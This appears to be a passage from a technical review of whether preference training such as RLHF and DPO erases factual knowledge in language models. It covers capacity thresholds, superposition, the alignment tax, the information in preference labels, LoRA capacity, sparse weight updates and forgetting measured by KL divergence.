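Now let facts make up a share *r* of the mixture. A bit spent on facts is worth *rp*, and a bit spent on web text is worth (1 − r)αA · M^(−α−1). The best use of a small network is to spend everything on web text. Facts become worth storing only once web text has taken up

M₀ = [(1 − r)αA / (rp)]^(1/(α+1))

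bits. A network with less capacity than M₀ learns none of the facts, and one with at least M₀ + H learns them all. A slight change in the mixture or in the size of the model can therefore take it from almost no facts to most of them.

To test this, Gu and colleagues mixed synthetic biographies with educational web pages and trained models on 32 billion tokens. They counted an attribute as learned if the model completed the sentence with exactly the right value. Random guessing would score 0.44 percent. A dash marks a mixture they did not run.

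| Share of biographies in the mixture | 70M model, 320,000 people: correct (%) | 410M model, 1.28 million people: correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.39 |
| 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.42 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | – |
| 0.30 | 7.3 | 0.45 |
| 0.35 | 27.5 | – |
| 0.40 | 40.4 | about 80 |
| 0.45 | 58.1 | – |

The 70-million-parameter model had room for all the biographies. Each contains about 46 bits apart from the name, so 320,000 of them come to roughly 15 million bits, while the model could hold about 140 million at two bits per parameter. On the knapsack account, the model does not store the biographies because web text is a better use of the space.

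Longer training did not help when biographies made up 20 percent of the mixture. Gu and colleagues extended the 70M run to 512 billion tokens, or about 3,000 exposures to each biography. Accuracy stayed near zero, even though about 1,000 exposures had been enough for near-maximum storage when Allen-Zhu and Li trained on biographies alone. Similar thresholds appeared in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, and also in the loss, so they don't depend on the strict scoring.

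The theory also predicts that a single fact is worth storing only if it appears more often than a threshold frequency proportional to 1/M^(α+1), where M is the model's size. The web-text loss gave α ≈ 0.283, so the predicted exponent was 1.283. The measured exponent was 1.152, which means that doubling a model's size lets it learn facts a little less than half as common.

Surprisingly, the 410M model learned more biographies when Gu and colleagues removed some from its training data. With biographies making up 20 percent of the training mix, it learned almost nothing from all 1.28 million, but got 37.5 percent of attributes right when they kept a random half, since each remaining person then appeared twice as often. Its loss on web text also rose, from 2.668 to 2.688, as expected if the biographies had taken capacity from web text. One run doesn't fit this explanation, because with 62.5 percent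 of the biographies, the loss rose by just as much but accuracy was only 1.2 percent. The model may have stored partial information that exact matching misses, or the rise may have had another cause. The researchers didn't repeat every run with different random seeds because of the high computing costs.

The theory describes a network that has already found the best possible allocation, so it doesn't account for how long training takes to get there. Near the threshold, the 70M model still learned, but the number of steps it needed grew faster than exponentially as the share of biographies fell. Slow learning may explain some of the crowding out, as it did with the junk data.

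### Continued training and a short tuning stage

Preference training starts from a finished network, so the most relevant runs are those in which Gu and colleagues continued training an existing model. They took a one-billion-parameter model partway through its original training and trained it further on a mixture of biographies and the Pile, the text collection it had learned from. They stopped a run early if the loss on the Pile rose by 0.03. The benchmarks in the last column cover reading, commonsense and science.

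| Biographies | Share of the mixture | Tokens (billions) | Attributes correct (%) | Rise in loss on the Pile | Change in average benchmark score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.56 million | 0.2 | 64 | 0.39 | 0.016 | −2.01 |
| 2.56 million | 0.4 | 24 (stopped early) | 4.66 | 0.030 | −2.65 |
| 1.28 million | 0.2 | 64 | 32.94 | 0.022 | −1.51 |

The first row fits poorly with a zero-sum account, because the model got worse on the Pile and lost two points on the benchmarks without learning any biographies that the test could detect. The model in the last row learned about a third of the attributes, yet its benchmark scores fell slightly less, although the difference is within the noise. Its loss on the Pile rose by only 0.006 more than in the first row. So most of the damage occurred without any detectable gain in stored facts. Gu and colleagues attribute the rising loss on the Pile to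 catastrophic forgetting, which is accidental and can happen even when the network has space to spare. Because they compared these models with the original checkpoint, rather than with one trained for equally long on the Pile alone, their results don't show how much of the damage the biographies caused.

The logic of marginal value still applies to tuning. A network keeps what its current training rewards, and if space is short, losing whatever contributes least to that reward reduces it the least.

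These thresholds don't carry over to preference training, because they describe a mixture in which old and new data appear together for tens of billions of tokens. Preference training usually includes no pre-training text, so forgetting a fact that no prompt touches barely raises the loss. The KL divergence penalty gives some protection, but mainly on the training prompts. In the knapsack picture, this makes old facts easy to displace, but only if the new material needs their space, which depends on how many bits the preference data contain. A short tuning stage with small updates also ends long before the network reaches an ideal allocation of its capacity.

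In an appendix, Gu and colleagues estimated how popular a subject has to be, measured by Wikipedia page views, before a model reliably answers questions about it. They tested 30 released models, both base and instruction-tuned, and most fell close to a single line relating popularity to model size. If tuning routinely erased rare facts, tuned models should need more popular subjects than base models of the same size. No such difference stands out, but the test is coarse. Estimates of GPT-4's size from the same line range from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion parameters, so a moderate loss of facts could easily go unnoticed.

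### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, use compression to argue that pre-training should be the last thing to give way. They treat a model as a program that compresses its training data, and consider a large pre-training dataset D₁, a much smaller alignment dataset D₂, and a still smaller dataset D₃ from further training. Let k = |D₁| / |D₂| and l = |D₃| / |D₂|, and let γ₁ and γ₂ be normalized measures of how well the model compresses the first two. Their theorem is that, as D₃ grows,

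dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl).

Compression of the alignment data changes about *k* times as fast as compression of the pre-training data. If pre-training used 100,000 times as much data, compression of the alignment data would change about 100,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues call this elasticity, by analogy with two springs in series, where the weaker one stretches further. It suggests that during preference training, the model should lose what it learned in SFT long before it loses facts from pre-training. Yuan's results fit this pattern, since DPO damaged router labels that the model had just learned in SFT.

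The theorem does not establish whether compression improves or worsens. The ordinary compression rate is compressed length divided by original length, so lower is better. Ji and colleagues subtract this rate from a constant to get γ, so a higher γ is better, but they describe lower as better and therefore interpret a rise in γ as a loss. Their proof also drops a term as large as the result it gives for D₁. Restoring that term keeps the factor of *k*, but the pre-training data then compress slightly worse as D₃ grows and the alignment data slightly better. The mathematics supports the claim that the two kinds of data differ in sensitivity, but the claim that alignment is lost first needs experimental evidence.

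In those experiments, Ji and colleagues trained models on up to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more examples in the first stage began the second with higher scores, but their scores fell faster. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pre-training, and it also appeared when the second stage used DPO. The experiments measured tone and safety, not whether the models retained factual knowledge. The second dataset also directly contradicted the first, whereas the theorem assumes independent datasets.

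Other assumptions of the theorem fit preference tuning poorly. It assumes that the model trains on all three datasets together, whereas preference training comes afterwards and usually leaves D₁ out. It also assumes that the datasets share one heavy-tailed (Pareto) distribution of probabilities, an assumption that Ji and colleagues name as the main limitation of their theory.

Even a correct version would give little information about rare facts, because it concerns average compression over all of pre-training. Suppose knowing the date of Tarnholt's founding saves a model 9 bits each time the date appears, and it appears 36 times in 15 trillion tokens. If the model forgot a million facts like it, its average loss would rise by about 0.00002 bits per token. Average compression could therefore stay nearly the same while the model lost many obscure facts.

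## How features share the dimensions of a layer

Bits per parameter measure how much a network's weights hold in total. Allocated capacity is a closer measure of how much room a particular fact has, because it describes one feature's share of a layer's dimensions. A layer with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 feature directions at right angles to one another, but a language model has to distinguish far more people, towns and phrases than that.

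### Why overlapping directions can work

Superposition gets around this limit by letting the directions overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks learn to do this. Their network receives a list *x* of feature values, most of them zero on any given input, and compresses it into a shorter list *h*. It then tries to rebuild the original:

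h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Column *i* of *W* is the vector wᵢ for feature *i*, *b* is a learned offset, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero.

Suppose three features, for Tarnholt and two other towns, share a plane, with unit vectors 120 degrees apart. When a text mentions only Tarnholt, *h* is Tarnholt's vector. Its dot product with each town's vector is 1 for Tarnholt and −1/2 for the other two. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the network recovers the input exactly. But when a text mentions all three towns equally, the vectors cancel and *h* is zero, so later layers cannot distinguish this text from one that mentions none of them.

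*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, covers this arrangement and an even simpler one, in which two features point in opposite directions along a single dimension. Each feature has the value 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. If the network kept only one of them, its expected squared error would be *p*. If they share the dimension, errors occur only when both are active, and the expected squared error is 2p². For features that are active one time in a hundred, that is 0.0002 instead of 0.01. Sharing adds little error as long as the features rarely occur together.

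A linear readout without a ReLU recovers only half of each feature's variance from the same activations, however rare the features are. The ReLU readout recovers about 99 percent at *p* = 0.01. A linear probe can therefore score poorly on a feature that the network's later layers extract almost perfectly.

### Measuring a feature's share

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity that a layer allocates to feature *i* as

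Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over all features, including *i* itself. A feature at right angles to every other feature has a capacity of 1, and overlaps reduce it. Features with no vector count as 0. Elhage and colleagues use the same quantity under the name "dimensionality".

Each of the three towns has a capacity of 1 / (1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3, and the total is 2, the number of dimensions. If training doubles the length of Tarnholt's vector, its product with itself becomes 4 and its products with the other towns become −1. Its capacity rises to 16/18, or 0.89, while the others fall to 1 / (1 + 1 + 1/4), or 0.44. The table lists further changes, including a new feature for whether the user sounds worried.

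| Arrangement | Tarnholt | Each of the other towns | New feature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three unit vectors 120 degrees apart | 0.67 | 0.67 | – | 2 |
| Tarnholt's vector doubled | 0.89 | 0.44 | – | 1.78 |
| Tarnholt's vector doubled, the other two turned to right angles with it and opposite each other | 1 | 0.50 | – | 2 |
| Original three, new unit vector in an unused third dimension | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 | 3 |
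| Original three, new unit vector in the same plane, opposite Tarnholt | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 1.94 |

A new feature doesn't affect the towns if it is at right angles to all the existing features, but that requires a spare dimension. Without one, the new feature has to overlap with at least one existing feature. In this small example of reallocation, Tarnholt drops from 0.67 to 0.40 even though its vector hasn't changed.

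Scherlis and colleagues prove that the features' total capacity can't exceed the number of dimensions, *D*. A feature's dot products with all the features form a vector, and the feature's capacity is the squared cosine of the angle between this vector and the feature's own coordinate axis. These vectors all lie in a space of at most *D* dimensions, because they are computed from feature vectors with *D* components. Each squared cosine is at most the squared length of the projection onto that space of a unit vector along the feature's axis. Added up over all the axes, these squared lengths equal the dimension of the space.

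If features are uncorrelated and vary equally, the measure is the squared correlation between a feature's true value and the value obtained by projecting the activations onto its vector. But Shi and colleagues caution that it describes only geometry. It doesn't establish how accurately a network recovers a feature or whether the network uses it, and it isn't a count of bits. For example, the two features that share one dimension have a capacity of 1/2 each, yet the ReLU readout recovers nearly all of their variance. A feature could therefore lose half its dimension without any visible effect on the model's answers.

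A total capacity close to *D* doesn't show that space is scarce either. If 10,000 unit vectors point in random directions in 1,000 dimensions, each has a capacity of about 0.09 and the total is about 909. Nearly any layer with many more features than dimensions will have a total close to *D*, whether or not adding another feature would do any harm. The claim about preference fine-tuning depends on the model being short of space, which the total can't establish.

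### Where the capacity goes

Scherlis and colleagues next ask which split of the capacity gives the lowest loss, *L*. They assume that extra capacity for a feature never raises the loss and that every permitted split is achievable with some arrangement of vectors.

Imagine that a little more capacity would lower the loss at a rate of 3 per dimension for the feature "Paris" and 1 per dimension for "Tarnholt". Moving 0.01 of a dimension from Tarnholt to Paris then lowers the loss by 0.02. Transfers like this keep paying off until the two rates are equal, or until one feature has nothing left to give or already has a whole dimension. At the optimum there is therefore a threshold λ such that

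- −∂L/∂Cᵢ ≤ λ for features with Cᵢ = 0,
- −∂L/∂Cᵢ = λ for features with Cᵢ between 0 and 1,
- −∂L/∂Cᵢ ≥ λ for features with Cᵢ = 1.

Gu and colleagues' knapsack theory applies the same reasoning to bits and datasets.

The rule gives actual numbers for a small network that Scherlis and colleagues solved exactly. Its task is to compute a weighted sum of squared features, Σ vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature *i*. The best allocation is

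Cᵢ = [(k − 1) / (k − 3)] · vᵢ/λ − 2 / (k − 3),

cut off at 0 and 1, with λ set so that the total comes to *D*. Here *k* is the kurtosis of the features, which is higher the more rarely they are active. The formula holds for *k* above 3. Below that, features don't share at all, and the *D* most important ones take a dimension each.

The next table applies the formula to a layer with two dimensions. The importances are invented. Each feature is active one time in five, so *k* = 9 if the active values are spread evenly around zero.

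| Feature | Importance | Capacity with four features | Capacity after adding a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| A mid-sized city | 4 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| A small town | 2 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| A hamlet | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The user sounds worried | 4 | – | 0.47 |

Adding the new feature doesn't change the share of the layer's dimensions that represents Paris, but it reduces the city's share by 40 percent and the town's by 70 percent. The hamlet already had no share. If enough features were added, the town's share would be the next to fall to zero.

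How much a fact matters to the pre-training loss depends on how often it comes up and how much knowing it lowers the loss each time, so rare facts are closest to the threshold. If preference training displaces facts, it should damage rare ones before famous ones. Displacement would be a poor explanation for a tuned model that forgot the capital of France as readily as the founding date of Tarnholt.

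Elhage and colleagues varied how often one feature occurred in a network with five features and two dimensions. When all five were equally frequent, their vectors formed a regular pentagon and each feature had 2/5 of a dimension. When one feature was more frequent than the rest, the other vectors lay further from its vector, and when it was rarer they lay closer. Below a certain frequency, the arrangement changed abruptly to one in which that feature's vector was zero and the other four formed two opposite pairs. For each setting, the researchers fitted the network several times and kept the best result, so the experiment compares finished networks and doesn't show a trained network losing a feature when its data change.

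A fact also involves more than one feature. The year 1843 appears in thousands of facts, so its feature could keep its share of capacity while Tarnholt's shrank. The weights compute the link between the two, and this computation has separate limits. For certain families of yes-or-no tasks, Shi and colleagues report that a layer of width *m* can represent exponentially many answers, but that a network of that width can compute only about m²/log m of them, under assumptions about its depth and parameters. Allocated capacity doesn't measure this limit on computation, which may matter more for recalling facts.

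### A short run on a different loss

The marginal-value rule describes the optimum of a single loss, but preference tuning trains the model briefly on a different loss. Under that loss, a fact that no prompt involves has no marginal value, however famous it is. Famous facts are probably still better preserved, because more prompts involve them and they start with more capacity, but this no longer follows from the rule.

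Even long training doesn't guarantee that a model finds the best arrangement of features. Elhage and colleagues had to fit their model repeatedly because gradient descent often settled on a worse arrangement, even with only five features.

### Dropped features and crowded ones

Whether a layer drops rare features at all depends on its width. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the same kind of toy network on 10,000 features, with about 50 active at a time. In narrow networks the features split into two groups, one with vectors of ordinary length and one with almost none. This happened even when all the features were equally frequent. Above a critical width, every feature had a vector. With *E* features active out of *n*, the critical width grows roughly as

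E · ln(n/E),

times a constant that is not far from 1. For 50 out of 10,000, the expression comes to about 265. When some features were more frequent than others, those occupied more dimensions, and the rarest were the last to gain a vector as the width increased.

Above the critical width, a new feature adds crosstalk, where an active feature slightly disturbs the readings for others, but it doesn't push out any existing features. In wide networks, the total error from crosstalk grows roughly as E² ln(n/E) divided by the width, so going from 50 to 51 active features would raise it by about 4 percent. The prediction that the rarest features vanish first therefore holds only below the critical width. In wider layers, rare features still have less room, but they don't disappear.

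Some evidence suggests that released models represent every feature, with overlap between them. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, examined four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its vector from the matrix that produces the model's output. The average squared overlap between these vectors fell roughly in proportion to 1/width, as it does when a network represents every feature and spreads the vectors out evenly. In the paper's toy networks, rare features had shorter vectors and larger overlaps. But a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens is far smaller than the number of facts in the training text, so a model could have a vector for every token and still have no vector for many obscure towns.

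*Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026) used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into a small number of active directions from a large learned dictionary. In a middle layer of Pythia-410M, it found about 28,700 features, with about 218 active at a time. The same expression, *E* · ln(n/E), gives a critical width of 1,065, close to the model's actual width of 1,024. But the dictionary had only 32,768 entries, so the autoencoder could not have found many more features than it did, and a larger dictionary might have given a different critical width.

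Sarkar and Deka then trained narrower networks to reproduce the output probabilities of Pythia-410M. They calculated that a network of width 128 has room for 3,446 of the features and drops the other 25,219. Yet the results of probes for six broad properties, such as whether a text is in French or about sports, changed by only 1.27 percentage points on average. They conclude that the narrow network lost thousands of features that each contribute very little. That is plausible, but they assumed that features drop out in order of importance and did not check individual features. Width also can't explain all of the mismatch with the original model, which was 1.32 nats per token at width 128 and still 0.59 nats in a network as wide as the original. The probe results do show that a test of broad topics reveals little about lost detail.

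### Young's theory of the alignment tax

*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) defines the tax using directions in the activations of a single layer. The unit vector *v* is the direction in which activations move when the model becomes safer, and the unit vector *c* is the direction that improves some capability fastest. Tuning shifts the activations by δ, and the KL divergence penalty limits the length of this shift to a budget *B*. The gain in safety is *v* · δ, and the change in capability is *c* · δ.

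The tax rate is the squared length of the projection of *v* onto the space that all the capability directions span:

τ = ‖P_C v‖².

With one capability at an angle α to the safety direction, τ is cos² α. The largest safety gain ΔS that is compatible with a capability change ΔC is

ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α · √(B² − ΔC²).

If the capability must not change, ΔC is zero and the largest possible gain is B sin α, or B√(1 − τ). When α is 90 degrees, the full gain *B* is available. At 60 degrees, the tax rate τ is 0.25 and 87 percent of the gain remains. At 0 degrees, no gain is possible, because any movement toward safety also changes the capability.

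That change need not be a loss. At 0 degrees the formula gives ΔS = ΔC, so safety and capability improve together, yet the tax rate is 1, which Young describes as the case in which any gain in safety requires a loss of capability. A loss requires the directions to point away from each other, and squaring the projection removes the sign that distinguishes the two cases. Young discusses helpful overlap separately, as a "negative tax". The tax rate is best understood as a measure of how closely safety is tied to the capabilities, whether that helps or harms them.

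Young then splits the rate into two parts:

τ ≈ τ₀ + m′/d.

The irreducible part, τ₀, comes from overlaps that reflect the subject matter. Young's example is persuasive writing, which may draw on the same skills as manipulation. The packing part, m′/d, comes from *m′* capabilities that are unrelated to safety but share a layer of *d* dimensions with it. The squared dot product of two random unit vectors in *d* dimensions averages 1/d, and *m′* of these add up to m′/d. With 100 unrelated capabilities and 4,096 dimensions, the packing part is about 2.4 percent. Keeping all 100 exactly unchanged would reduce the largest possible safety gain by only about 1.2 percent.

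*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes features that share dimensions because they are related, such as the days of the week, from features that share them only to save space, such as marine biology and abstract algebra.

Under this split, doubling the width of a layer should halve the packing part and leave the irreducible part unchanged. Young proposes measuring the tax on each task across models of different sizes. The overlap was incidental if the tax keeps shrinking, but the task is inherently tied to safety if the tax levels off.

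This scheme is hard to apply to facts because there are so many of them. The packing part shrinks with width only if the number of unrelated capabilities grows more slowly than the number of dimensions. If each unrelated fact counts as a capability with its own random direction, 4,096 facts fill a layer of 4,096 dimensions. The tax rate is then 1, and every shift affects at least one fact. But the effect on any single fact is small, because a shift of length *B* typically moves the activations by about *B*/64 along an unrelated direction. Whether that changes the model's output depends on how far the correct answer was ahead of the alternatives, which the tax rate doesn't measure.

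The theory also treats the directions as fixed, so no feature gains or loses allocated capacity. A capability declines because tuning has shifted the activations along its direction, which is closer to a readout failure than to reallocation. More width would help with either problem. So even if the decline is smaller in larger models, as Bai and colleagues' benchmark results suggest, that wouldn't show that facts had lost capacity in the smaller ones.

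Young's results assume that safety and capabilities correspond to fixed directions, and that the shift is too small to rotate them. They also use one average shift in place of the different shifts on different inputs. The figure of m′/d assumes that unrelated directions are random, but the features of trained networks are arranged with some structure. Young lists five earlier findings that fit the theory, including the success of weight averaging in Lin and colleagues' experiments, but does not count them as evidence, because any theory with an adjustable degree of conflict would fit them too. The paper contains proofs of the theorems but no tests on trained models, and Young leaves the measurements across model sizes to future work.

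## How much preference training writes into the weights

Preference training can displace many facts only if it has to store a lot of information in the model's weights. The training objectives give a first indication of how much, because they define what training has to change in the model.

### The two objectives

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, give the usual RLHF objective for a prompt *x* as

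J(θ) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π₀),

where the average E runs over answers *y* that the model itself writes. π_θ is the model in training, π₀ is the model before this stage, and r(x, y) is the reward, which in RLHF comes from the reward model. The KL divergence is the average of log [π_θ(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] over the same answers, so it rises when the model often writes things that it used to write rarely. The coefficient β determines how heavily this counts against the reward.

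The best possible solution has a simple form:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. It multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows with the reward. In the Tarnholt example, tuning raised the odds of 1871 against 1843 from 20:60 to 50:30, a factor of 5. That takes a reward difference of β · ln 5, or about 1.6β. With β = 0.05, the value in Chen and colleagues' experiments, a difference of 0.08 is enough. A slight liking for the railway story could therefore flip the date, and nothing in the formula requires the model to lose 1843. The ideal solution is pure output reweighting. A real network only approximates it, using weights that also serve every other prompt.

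DPO starts from the same formula. Solving it for the reward gives β log [π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] plus a term that is equal for all answers to a prompt, so that term cancels when two answers are compared. If the chance that a labeler prefers one answer is a logistic function of the difference in reward, developers can fit the model to the comparisons directly. In the notation of *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025), the loss is

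L = −E log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] ).

Here y_w is the preferred answer, y_l the rejected one, π_ref a frozen copy of the starting model, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. With β = 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss only to 0.63, so training changes the probabilities much more than this. The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, so it can fall even while both answers become less probable. DPO has no separate KL penalty. The reference model and β limit the changes, but only through the answers in the dataset.

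### Counting the bits in the labels

A comparison label picks one of two answers, so it carries at most 1 bit, and 300,000 labels carry at most 300,000 bits. An 8-billion-parameter model that stores 2 bits per parameter holds 16 billion bits, so the labels would take up at most about 0.002 percent of its capacity.

Much of each bit is noise, since Ouyang and colleagues' labelers agreed only about 73 percent of the time. If all labelers independently reported a shared preference with the same accuracy, they would have to be right about 84 percent of the time to agree that often, and each label would carry only about 0.36 bits about the shared preference. A network could still memorize the noise, so the upper limit remains 1 bit per label.

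The attributes of one of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented people take about 47.6 bits to describe, so 16 billion bits could describe about 336 million people. If the model were completely full and every new bit pushed out an old one, 300,000 bits would displace about 6,300 of those people, too few for any ordinary benchmark to detect.

However, DPO also raises and lowers the probability of whole answers, and a model can memorize their text as well as learn from the labels. If each of the 600,000 answers has 300 tokens and each token takes about 1 bit to memorize, memorizing them all would take 180 million bits, or 1.1 percent of the model's storage. A model needs far less than that to learn that labelers like lists and polite openings. The estimate can therefore vary several hundredfold, depending on how much of the text the model memorizes.

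### Small adapters as a measure of demand

Researchers can use LoRA to test how much training writes into the weights, by shrinking the trainable additions until learning suffers. In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman and his colleagues at Thinking Machines trained Llama-3.1-8B by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. An adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible, reached the same accuracy as training all the weights.

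They attribute this to the reward entering each update through a single number, the advantage, which measures how much better an answer scored than the other answers to the same problem. If the advantage can take *B* values, each answer provides at most log₂ *B* bits about what the reward favours, regardless of model size. At 1 bit per answer, about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each provide 320,000 bits, while the rank-1 adapter has 3 million parameters. SFT provides information with every token, so it supplies roughly a thousand times as much when answers are thousands of tokens long.

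A reward model gives a graded score instead of marking answers right or wrong, but 16 distinguishable levels would raise the limit only to 4 bits per answer. The argument applies to policy-gradient methods such as PPO, but not to DPO, which learns from the text of fixed answers.

*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) measured the capacity of LoRA adapters by training them on random token sequences, as Morris and colleagues did with whole networks. On a frozen model with 2.2 million parameters, the adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, compared with 3.95 when all the weights were trainable. Rank-1 adapters on two Qwen2.5 models stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per parameter, and those figures were still rising when training stopped. At 2 bits per parameter, Schulman's 3-million-parameter adapter could hold about 6 million bits, 20 times as many as 300,000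 labels carry, and a rank-16 adapter on a 7-billion-parameter model could hold about 80 million.

Tan and colleagues also measured how much of this capacity an ordinary task uses. They trained a 2.2-million-parameter adapter on 2,000 three-digit additions, using SFT and GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, in separate runs. Both methods raised accuracy from 77 percent to about 94 or 95 percent. To isolate what the adapters had stored about individual examples, the researchers compared how well the adapters compressed the answers to training problems and to unseen ones, then subtracted the same difference for adapters trained on other additions. The SFT adapters had stored about 193 bits specific to their training examples and the GRPO adapters about 57, although both had capacity for millions of bits.

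In another test, the training data contained secrets, such as a random two-digit code for a fictitious user. SFT stored 92 percent of the bits in the two-digit secrets, while GRPO stored none. For a secret that appeared 64 times, at most ten of the 1,536 answers GRPO sampled were correct, so there was little to reward. With the additions, the model often wrote the correct answer, and each rewarded answer reinforced the full text. The 1-bit limit therefore applies to what the reward reveals, and does not stop a model from storing more about answers it already writes often.

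### Why a small demand can still do damage

These estimates limit how much the model learns about preferences, but not how much it loses in the process, because a change that takes little information to specify can still erase a lot.

In Yuan's experiment, for example, the labels of the 647 preference pairs carried at most 647 bits, yet accuracy on the router task fell by 30 points. An update can even do harm without storing any new information in the weights. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, reports a case in which adding random numbers to a model's weights, scaled to the size of a real post-training update, cut accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 60 percent to 5 percent.

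A large drop in scores after preference training is therefore poor evidence that the training took capacity away from facts. Even if each new bit stored displaced one bit of factual knowledge, memorizing every answer text in the example above would displace only about 1 percent of what the model has stored. Rare facts might suffer more than others, but a loss of tens of points on a broad test would point to interference or a changed output format.

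### Which weights change

If preference training left most weights unchanged, most facts would presumably be safe. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared released models before and after training with seven algorithms, including PPO and DPO. Across ten models, training typically changed only 5 to 30 percent of the parameters. DPO left 81.4 percent of the weights unchanged in Tülu 3 8B and 95.2 percent in the 70B version. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15 percent unchanged.

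The changed weights were spread over nearly all the matrices in every layer, except the normalization layers. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated a DPO run but trained only the weights that had changed the first time, the new model matched the original in 94 percent of its weights and scored slightly higher on average. They suggest that sparse updates might explain why reinforcement learning preserves existing abilities better than SFT.

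Most of this sparsity comes from limited numerical precision. The models store their weights in BF16, a 16-bit format with about eight significant binary digits, so a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight disappears in rounding. For a weight of 0.02, that threshold is about 0.00008, while one training step at a typical learning rate for reinforcement learning moves the weight by about 0.000003. About 26 steps in the same direction have to add up before the stored number changes.

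Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured this in five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, trained on mathematics with GRPO. About 99 percent of the parameters received a non-zero gradient at each step, but about 99 percent had the same BF16 value before and after the step. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports the same gap in a 30-billion-parameter model under five reinforcement learning set-ups. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) provides the clearest test. Repeating its training with 32-bit weights produced models that performed identically, without any sparsity in their weight updates.

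The same rounding affects DPO. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026), which includes DPO runs on a one-billion-parameter Llama model, describes how 32-bit training can change every weight while direct BF16 updates lose the small changes. Rounding can make other kinds of training look sparse too. When Altaf first fine-tuned small models with the weights stored in BF16, 77 to 98 percent of the weights never changed.

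Precision does not explain the whole difference between the stages. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) adjusts its count for the size of each weight and still finds 36 to 92 percent of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with typically 0.6 to 18.8 percent after SFT. Reinforcement learning usually runs at lower learning rates, because larger steps make it unstable, so more of its changes fall below the rounding threshold. DPO can also produce dense updates. Mukherjee and colleagues found that it left only about 7 percent of Zephyr's weights unchanged, which they attribute to preference data unlike the model's own writing. They describe Zephyr as a case of DPO without prior SFT, although it did go through SFT first.

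Preference training often moves each weight less than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does, so it is less likely to overwrite facts wholesale. But the number of changed weights doesn't show how many facts are intact, because a fact may depend on thousands of weights, and a few of them may matter much more than the rest.

The rank of the update, which counts the independent directions in which it changes a weight matrix, is no better a measure of stored information. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the DPO update to Tülu 3 8B had 99.8 percent of the maximum rank. A matrix of random numbers also has full rank, so a high rank doesn't show that the update stores much information. Altaf trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with DPO and counted only directions at least 1 percent as strong as the strongest. By that count, the update had 96.6 percent of the maximum rank, and random noise had 99.6 percent.

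The strongest direction, however, held 5.8 percent of the update's energy (its squared size), compared with 0.6 percent for noise. The update had a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones. Altaf then randomly swapped half of the preference labels, which left no consistent preference to learn, and the strongest direction still held 5.7 percent. In this experiment, which covered one small model and a modest preference strength, the shape of the update did not show how much the model had learned about preferences. In the DPO stage of OLMo 2, another model Altaf examined, rounding may account for much of the tail.

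### Forgetting and KL divergence

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for something that predicts how much a model forgets. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with either SFT or GRPO, and varied the training settings over dozens of runs. GRPO used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. They tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks, including TruthfulQA and MMLU (a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects). At the same accuracy on the new task, the GRPO models had lost much less performance on these benchmarks than the SFT models.

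The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and the tuned model, measured on prompts from the new task. A quadratic curve fitted to the language-model results explained 71 percent of the variation in forgetting. The same kind of curve explained 96 percent in a small image classifier, where the researchers could run many more tests. In that classifier, the size of the weight changes explained only 34 to 58 percent, depending on the measure, and changes in the activations explained 52 to 55 percent.

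The classifier also let Shenfeld and colleagues separate the effect of KL divergence from that of the training method. It had to tell whether a digit was even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even one. They calculated the set of correct labels closest to the original model's predictions and used it for SFT. The resulting classifier forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning.

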